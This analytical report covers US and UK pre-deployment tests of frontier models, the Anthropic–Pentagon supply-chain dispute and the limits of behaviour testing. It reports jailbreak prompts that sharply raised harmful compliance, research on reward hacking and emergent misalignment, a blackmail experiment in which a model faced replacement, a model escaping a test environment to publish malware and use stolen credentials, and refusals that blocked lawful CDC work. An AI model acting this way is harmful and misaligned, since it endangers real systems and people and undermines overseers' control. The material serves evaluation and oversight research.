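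NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards. For the hacking and programming tasks, the testers ran each model as an agent. Their software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, turned its reply into a command, ran the command in a sealed-off virtual environment, and returned the result. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

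The American hacking test used Cybench, a public set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges from competitions. In each, the player must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. In the o1 test, every model had ten attempts at each challenge and solved it if one attempt succeeded. The British test used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which experts had sorted by difficulty. An "apprentice" challenge suits somebody with one to three years of professional experience.

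| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model compared with it | o1 | Best model compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice hacking challenges solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine learning model, average score | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
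| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The differences between the models' scores are uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36% on the apprentice challenges in November and 46% a month later, when the British institute used it as a comparison for o1. The o1 test had only 13 apprentice challenges, so each was worth almost eight points. On Cybench the standard error, a measure of how far a score might shift with a different sample of challenges, was also about eight points, so o1's ten-point lead is weak evidence by itself. The results for individual challenges are better evidence. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) show in their technical report that o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved and three more, all in cryptography, and it solved one of those three on all ten attempts. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

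The US institute tested the models' biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most question types, but with bioinformatics software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

The testers easily bypassed Claude's safeguards. In their technical report on the model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how British testers reused an attack prompt they had written for the previous version, without changing it. The new Claude complied with 77.8% of a set of harmful requests on the first attempt, and with 97.8% when the testers tried each request five times. The attack did not make the model noticeably less capable, as its accuracy on hard science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. When Claude acted as an agent with tools, a simple template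 raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

For o1, NSA and CISA staff read transcripts of the hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were and where the models were strong or weak. The version tested had faults in its use of tools, which the testers worked around, and lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release. OpenAI mentioned the two institutes' tests in its system card for o1 but left out the results.

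Both technical reports warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe or ready for release. Testers had little time, and determined users would probably find better techniques. The scores also became outdated quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests into 2025, puts the average success rate on apprentice-level tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

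### Claude and nuclear secrets

The NNSA had started earlier than the institute. From April 2024 its staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether it could help people develop nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Microsoft's GPT-4 service for the intelligence agencies went live on 2 May 2024, so this is true only if the NNSA had Claude running before then. The NNSA's installation was for testing, and Palantir did not offer Claude to analysts on a classified network until November 2024.

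The NNSA's staff could check Claude's answers against secret ones, but Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the testing was so sensitive. The public therefore doesn't know how often, if ever, either model gave a dangerous answer.

One product became public in August 2025, when Anthropic announced a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations about nuclear topics as harmless or concerning. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. So the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and tested it on artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right. They repeated this cycle to make the classifier more precise.

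FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones out of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have had roughly a four in ten chance of making no errors on 80.

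This error rate would matter in real use because harmful conversations are rare. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a 1% rate of false alarms would produce about ten false alarms for every real case. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic during a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running.

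Heidy Khlaaf, by now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the classifier solves a problem that may not exist. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls the company's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, and that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is unnecessary. Her argument is strong against the idea that Claude might recite a secret, but weaker against the possibility that a model could help somebody find, combine and understand public material. The NNSA's tests could help determine how much that help adds, but their results are secret.

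Anthropic planned to share its method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it. The partnership became uncertain in 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

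The classifier is also hard to transfer to a classified network. Anthropic runs it on traffic it can see, but the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Weapons scientists at Los Alamos also have good reasons to ask questions the classifier would flag.

### The case for testing misuse first

The institute and the NNSA both examined what a hostile or reckless person could do with a model. This was a sensible place to start because anyone can try to misuse a public model, while the people on a classified network have clearances and work for the government. A weapon built with a chatbot's help could also kill people who had never used one. Developers could not reliably check for this danger themselves. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for countering nuclear terrorism, told Axios that her agency was "uniquely situated" for this kind of evaluation.

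Capability tests are also easier to reuse. If a model can't help with a nerve agent in the institute's tests, the same weights are unlikely to do much better on an agency's network, although new tools or further training could change that. But each agency needs its own behaviour tests, and in late 2024 there were few classified deployments to test. Leaving behaviour tests to the agencies was reasonable, as long as the agencies ran them.

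The division still left a gap. On 13 January 2025, eight weeks after the joint results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, Amazon offered an upgraded version of that model in its top secret cloud. An intelligence official deciding whether to use it could learn from the two institutes how well it solved hacking puzzles and how easily a user could get around its refusals. The second finding was of some use, since employees with clearances can also have bad intentions. But the institutes had not tested whether the model would drop a caveat from an intelligence report, invent a source, or obey instructions a foreign agent had hidden in a document. Analysts are much more likely to run into those faults, and under NSM-25 their own agencies were responsible for testing for them.

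## The dispute over Claude and the court record of its testing, 2026

Most of what the public knows about how the Pentagon tests frontier models for classified use comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic sued in March 2026, after the Pentagon excluded the company as a supply chain risk. To argue over whether Claude was dangerous, both sides had to address what Anthropic can do to a model after delivering it and who checks the model before anyone relies on it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the answers in a ruling on 27 August 2026, which is the fullest public evidence on the behaviour tests that NSM-25 had left to each agency.

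### "Any lawful use"

The dispute grew out of talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon in the autumn of 2025 about whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and wanted them replaced with a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

Anthropic had already loosened its restrictions considerably. In 2024 its exceptions for intelligence agencies still left malicious cyber operations banned. By January 2026, according to Lin's order, the policy for the Pentagon's partner platforms allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. During the talks the company agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions. It kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without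 a human decision.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained these limits in three months of emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei said that, based on Claude's training and testing, the company did not think the model was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also told the court that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. Better test results could resolve the concern about reliability but would do little about the gap in the law or the conflict with the company's values.

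In a memorandum on AI strategy on 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the Pentagon's position a general rule by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

The case for the rule is sensible. Laws and the chain of command already limit what soldiers may do, and officials who answer to an elected president are supposed to interpret those limits. A commander whose tools come with a company's restrictions has to guess how the company would interpret them in an emergency. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself.

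The mistrust grew after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Press reports later said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the part its technology played, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes at length from a later appeals court opinion. Michael wrote that the questioning "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working." Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Lin could not tell from the government's records whether the concern was about Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation or something else. The government identified nothing Anthropic did to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use before it excluded the company.

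Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and never said the model was unsafe or insecure. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

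### The exclusion

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company and barred the US military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose that ban.

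Agencies moved quickly. The NNSA, Anthropic's partner in testing Claude against nuclear secrets, told its teams to pause work that used the company's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

Michael signed off a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth formally made the designation the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

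Hegseth had made two designations, under two laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act, applies to purchasing across the federal government, while 10 U.S.C. § 3252 is a narrower law for the Pentagon. Challenges to designations under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one before Lin in California, where it also challenged the announcements by Trump and Hegseth.

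On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the announcements and the section 3252 designation while the case continued, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The D.C. Circuit heard the full argument on 19 May.

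### What Anthropic can do after delivery

Anthropic's part in a classified deployment largely ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Lin treated the following facts as undisputed. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The weights do not change with use, and Anthropic cannot patch them the way a software company patches a program. To change Claude, it must train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

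If Claude's answers on a classified network changed between deliveries, the cause would almost certainly be a change in the instructions, search tools or documents that the contractor and the Pentagon control.

Lin also described the safeguards on Claude Gov, the government edition that the Pentagon has used through partner platforms since March 2025. Claude Gov has only some of the commercial Claude's protections. For the commercial version, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs live safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy.

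Its live monitoring is much weaker. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block the prompt or influence the answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Lin did not say who reads them, if anyone does. Whoever reads them would need to know the context, since software built to catch misuse by the public could give a routine question about targets a high risk score. Without such a reader, the monitor would do nothing to prevent misuse.

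The usage policy binds the customer only by contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, so it could have learned of a breach only from an official, a contractor or a newspaper. That may be why an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the Venezuela operation.

This weakens a claim on each side. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto", but a company that can neither see an operation nor stop its model from being used in it has no veto in the ordinary sense. The terms would not have physically prevented surveillance or autonomous killing either. They gave Anthropic a legal claim if the Pentagon broke them, and perhaps a reason to withhold the next version. That is a real inconvenience for a military planner, but a much smaller one than a model that shuts off in combat.

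### Who tests a new version

Before approving a new Claude model for operational use on a Pentagon system, cloud hosts and the Pentagon run security tests and evaluate the model independently. The evaluators give it prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behaviour with human responses and with model baselines, presumably the results of earlier or competing models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

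To test a new model on summarizing an intercepted message, for example, an evaluator might compare its summary with the old model's and with one written by an analyst. If the new model had started to drop names or dates, its summary would look worse than both. The comparison with the analyst is more demanding because it can also reveal faults that the two models share.

In the terms generally used for classified systems, the procedure Lin described is security testing plus behaviour evaluation. Someone other than the developer tests the government edition, with prompts resembling the work it will do. Whether this happened was an important open question in 2025, when Anthropic said only that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. The procedure does not include operational testing, because the evaluators compare answers and do not watch people work with the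 tool.

Many details of the testing remain private. The ruling does not name the Pentagon office that evaluates the models or give the number of prompts, the pass marks or the time allowed. Lin did not need these details to decide the case. It is also not public whether any version of Claude has ever failed. Outsiders therefore know that models must pass testing and roughly who does it, but not how hard it is to pass.

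### How far to trust the account

Nearly all of this comes from one witness, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who made a sworn declaration for the lawsuit. The company's chief science officer made another that covers some of the technology. The administrative record, the documents on which the Pentagon said it had based its decision, contained nothing about how Claude works after delivery or how the Pentagon tests it.

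Anthropic had an obvious interest in the declaration presenting the Pentagon's tests as thorough, because the more thorough they looked, the less plausible it was that the company could slip a harmful change past them. Ramasamy is also better placed to say whether Anthropic can reach a deployed model, which concerns his own company's systems, than to judge the quality of the evaluations. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluations, so he presumably depends on what customers and partners have told the company.

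Ramasamy's account is more credible because the Pentagon, which runs the tests and was defending its decision in court, offered no evidence against it. Lin noted in a footnote that the government's lawyers had relied on his description of the testing in their own argument. She used the declaration only as background on the technology, however, and said that her conclusion on whether the designation was lawful did not depend on it.

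The Pentagon's silence is weaker evidence than confirmation would be. The department might have kept quiet because the description was accurate, because the details were classified, or because showing that the tests it relies on were poor would have embarrassed it. Lin's finding is limited in the same way. She wrote that the government had not countered Anthropic's evidence that the existing tests would be enough to find vulnerabilities. That settles a point between the parties to the lawsuit, but not the technical question of whether such tests can catch a deliberately poisoned update.

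### Michael's case against Claude

Michael's memorandum was the only analysis behind the designation. He wrote that the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for an approval role, then became "increasingly hostile" in the press while private talks continued, and finally questioned the use of its model during active operations. He concluded that a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat to national security.

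He added several technical claims to this history. He said Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it felt someone had crossed one of its red lines. He also said the model could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Because nobody can fully inspect a model's reasoning, he argued, the Pentagon would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which are concealed ways to get into a system or change what it does.

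The government soon backed away from its claim about remote control. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he left this out and wrote only about the risk in model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and she concluded that they had conceded the point.

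Michael's argument about drift is also weak, because Anthropic cannot feed new data into a model it cannot reach. A more ordinary kind of drift does affect fixed models. The world changes while the weights stay the same, so a model may misread the name of a new unit or a code word introduced after its training. Any supplier's model would therefore need regular retesting, and replacement when it falls behind, whether the supplier is friendly or hostile.

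The remaining concern was updates. In the final version of its argument, the government claimed that Anthropic might deliver a new Claude that it had "poisoned" by secretly training it to reflect the company's moral and political judgements or to fail in certain situations. This is the most serious of Michael's claims, because Anthropic's lack of access after delivery would not stop it from building in such behaviour beforehand.

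The government's best example of a model's limits hindering a customer came from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. The order does not describe them, but a disease agency has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and public models often treat such questions as suspicious. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the refusals malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with the outcome.

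The incident supports the Pentagon on one point, that a developer's choices can stop a government customer from doing lawful work even if the customer never agreed to them. But it is poor evidence of sabotage, because the refusals were visible, the agency was using a product made for the general public, and the developer removed the obstacle when it learned of it. The worry about poisoned updates concerns faults that users do not notice.

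The Pentagon had also been auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions. Its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

### Lin's ruling

By August, Lin had to decide whether a possible secret change to a future model, together with the history of the dispute, made Anthropic a supply chain risk under section 3252. Congress wrote that law in 2010, when it was worried about foreign-made parts in military computer systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it.

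Lin held that the law did not cover Anthropic. She read it as aimed at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black box model. Lin reasoned that many suppliers could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public. She found no articulable basis to expect sabotage. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, so a fear about future models gave it no reason to act without warning.

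She also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national defence only days before calling it a threat. Michael had said a deal was close the day after the designation. Since then the government had discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the NSA had reportedly begun to use. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Hegseth was also required to discuss in his letters to Congress what milder measures he had considered, and he did not.

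The sequence of events is hard to explain as a security review, because Hegseth announced the conclusion on a Friday and his department wrote the analysis the following Monday. Some of the other evidence is less decisive. A buyer can need a product badly and distrust its maker, which would explain both the threat to compel supply and the threat to exclude it. The six-month phase-out could reflect only the time needed to retrain staff.

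Lin therefore ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it due process and broken section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, but not to treat a supplier as an enemy for being stubborn.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is some reason not to buy from Anthropic, but it does less to justify the wider measures, which covered agencies with no military role and, in Hegseth's announcement, companies whose dealings with Anthropic had nothing to do with defence.

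The Pentagon told the court that ordinary purchasing decisions would not be enough because Claude might still reach its systems through a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this concern, and that existing rules already let agencies bar unsuitable subcontractors.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The outcome was not a great surprise, because at the May hearing Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas had dwelt on how unpredictable it was, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

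The two courts considered much the same events and reached opposite results on almost every issue.

| Issue | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, for the Pentagon's national security systems | Section 4713, from the 2018 act on federal purchasing |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product, whatever the motive |
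| Milder measures | The Pentagon showed no sign of having considered them | It could make a clean break and skip a use-by-use inquiry |
| Advance notice | Anthropic had a right to it | Any error did no harm, because Anthropic was heard later |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The Pentagon acted on a refused contract term, not on advocacy |
| Result | Designation and announcements set aside | Designation stands |

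Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the opinion, the question under the 2018 law was whether any person might "manipulate" a product's design or operation to "deny" its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

Anthropic had argued, as it did before Lin, that it has no back door into Claude and no remote switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." A fixed model is safe from changes by its maker only until the customer replaces it. Models can fall behind within months, so the customer will soon want a new version, and the maker decides what goes into it.

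This is a strong reply to the argument about remote access. A developer's real power over a classified deployment comes during training, before any government evaluator sees the model. Lin had considered that stage, but she relied on the Pentagon's testing of each version, its control over when to install it, and the lack of any reason to think that Anthropic would cheat. The majority did not need to find that Anthropic would cheat, because under its reading an open decision to train a model with limits the customer does not want could be enough.

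The legal difference explains much of the disagreement. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But on free speech, the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin believed the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority believed it acted because it could not get a contract term it wanted. There is evidence for both views. Trump and Hegseth were plainly angry about the publicity, and the deadline they set was plainly about the contract term.

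One of Lin's findings complicates the majority's version. The government told her that it feared a secret change to the model whatever rights the contract gave it. If so, Anthropic could not have removed the danger by signing, and its refusal of the term cannot be the whole explanation. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that the refusal was evidence of this danger, since a supplier that openly rejects a use is more likely than others to build that rejection into its next model.

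### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" more narrowly. The 2018 law lists the word alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts often interpret a general word by the words around it. She argued that in this list it means intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions honestly and openly, and she did not think Congress meant the law to cover that.

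Two of Congress's wording choices favour the majority. Congress attached "maliciously" to one verb in the list but not to "manipulate", and it wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's own statements show it had other threats in mind.

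Henderson also made the more practical argument that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat. Her point applies beyond contract terms, because every developer of a frontier model shapes its behaviour in training, including what it refuses to do. If that counts as manipulation, then OpenAI, Google and xAI do it too, and the law offers little to separate a risky supplier from a safe one. The distinction then depends mostly on the Secretary's judgement about whom to trust. The majority would presumably say that Congress intended to leave that judgement to him. But this gives developers a reason to be careful about telling the Pentagon, even privately, that their own tests show a model to be unfit for some task.

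### The appeals

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, that he skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. The government had already rejected the comparison with Lin's decision in early September, when it told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

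Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

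On 2 April the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, against Lin's preliminary injunction in the California case. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, which has now ruled but may rule again. Meanwhile, Lin's August decision stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but the designation under the 2018 law still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it.

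## What tests before deployment can show about a classified model

The two courts disagreed about how far the Pentagon's testing could guard against a change Anthropic made in training, but neither had to decide how much passing a test proves. The answer depends mostly on statistics and how models behave, and it is much the same whether or not the supplier is trustworthy.

### No failures in 3,000 prompts

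Suppose evaluators give a new model 3,000 prompts and find nothing wrong with any answer. A model that fails rarely will often pass a test of that length by luck. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, its chance of getting through n prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, that value is very close to 3/n, a result called the rule of three. With 3,000 prompts the rule gives 0.1%, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than about once in a thousand prompts.

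A classified service that handles 100,000 queries a day could therefore still produce up to about 100 failures every day. That number is a ceiling, and the true figure might be two a day or none, but the test can't tell these cases apart. To bring the ceiling down to one failure a day, the evaluators would need 300,000 prompts without a failure. If checking an answer takes five minutes, that is more than twelve years of work for one person. (The figure of 3,000 is only an illustration.)

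Capabilities are easier to test than behaviour. When the American and British institutes tested o1 in 2024, o1 only had to solve a hacking challenge once to prove that it could. A behaviour evaluation is usually meant to show that something does not happen, and no number of clean answers can fully prove that.

The rule of three also assumes that prompts are independent and that graders notice every failure, and real tests often break these assumptions. If testers write 100 prompts and make 30 variants of each, they may learn little more than they would from the 100 originals, for which the ceiling is 3%. If graders notice only half of the failures, the ceiling doubles. Some failures are easy to overlook, such as a caveat missing from a summary.

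Most importantly, the test prompts have to resemble the real ones. Suppose a model handles 100,000 queries a day, one in a hundred concerns reports in a dialect the testers left out, and the model mistranslates half of those. It then makes 500 errors a day, five times the supposed ceiling, despite a perfect test score. A fault with a rare trigger is even harder to catch. If it appears on one prompt in a million, it has about a 0.3% chance of showing up in a test of 3,000 prompts, but at the same daily volume it would appear every ten days on average.

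### Training that changes more than its target

The further training used to make a government edition may change more about the model than intended, so the commercial version's test results may no longer apply.

*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, showed that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not mention them. On a few open-ended questions that the researchers selected, none of them about code, the model then gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate on a broader set of questions was lower. The effect disappeared when the researchers rewrote the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, although the code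 was the same. The model had apparently picked up something about the intent behind the examples.

Anthropic researchers found a similar spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding exercises, then trained it on real exercises where cheating earned a reward. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, though no one had trained it to do any of these things. Ordinary chat-based safety training made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

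Nobody has published evidence that training a model to accept documents with secret markings has similar effects, and such training is a much milder change than teaching a model to cheat. But developers could not have predicted these side effects from the training data alone and had to look for them.

Good behaviour seems to spread less readily to other settings. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training, which aims to make a model follow human values and intentions, "often generalizes poorly". He adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an earlier Anthropic study from May 2026, training a model directly on cases like those in a test raised its score on that test but not in separate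 audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. So a high score means less if the developer trained the model on something close to the test, and a customer usually cannot tell whether it did.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training to fix ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults on the tests the agents could see, and the improvement carried over to a test they had not seen, to longer audited conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also did better than 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These results are encouraging for faults that already have good public benchmarks, but there probably isn't one for dropping the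 caveat from an intelligence report.

### Models that use tools

The Pentagon's $200 million agreements of 2025 were for agents. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that a model is more likely to diverge from its trainers' goals when it acts with little supervision. Question-and-answer tests don't measure this risk.

Anthropic's best-known experiment on the subject, from 2025, put models in charge of email at a fictional company. In one version, the model learned from the messages that the company planned to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other insider misconduct in as many as 96% of the tested scenarios, and that models from other companies did similar things. The scenarios were contrived and left the model few good options. In later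 case studies, Anthropic collected less dramatic failures, such as agents altering records, hiding a change to code or mislabelling a transcript. These seem more likely than blackmail on an office network.

The most informative evidence came from four accidents, which Anthropic analyzed in a report published on 9 September 2026. In each, a Claude model broke into real computer systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model was supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but the outside firm that built the exercises had left the connection open by mistake. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of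 them to enter a real security company's database.

Anthropic had audited its models before release but conceded that the audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested them on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within its scope. When it built such a test afterwards, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so roughly 30% of the time.

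The UK AI Security Institute saw something similar in tests with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of the institute's 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, that result is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. A model that might go wrong once in many thousands of ordinary conversations can thus go wrong about one time in five on a particular kind of task, and an average over all tasks hides this.

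Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for the general public, but the Pentagon's users are among the few customers whose terms allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic is also reassured by its commercial safeguards. It found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, whereas Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything.

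Long tasks also make it harder to show that a failure rate is low. A tester who runs 43 agent tasks without a failure has shown only that the failure rate is below about 7%, and at ten hours each, those tasks take 430 hours of computer time.

### Models that recognize a test

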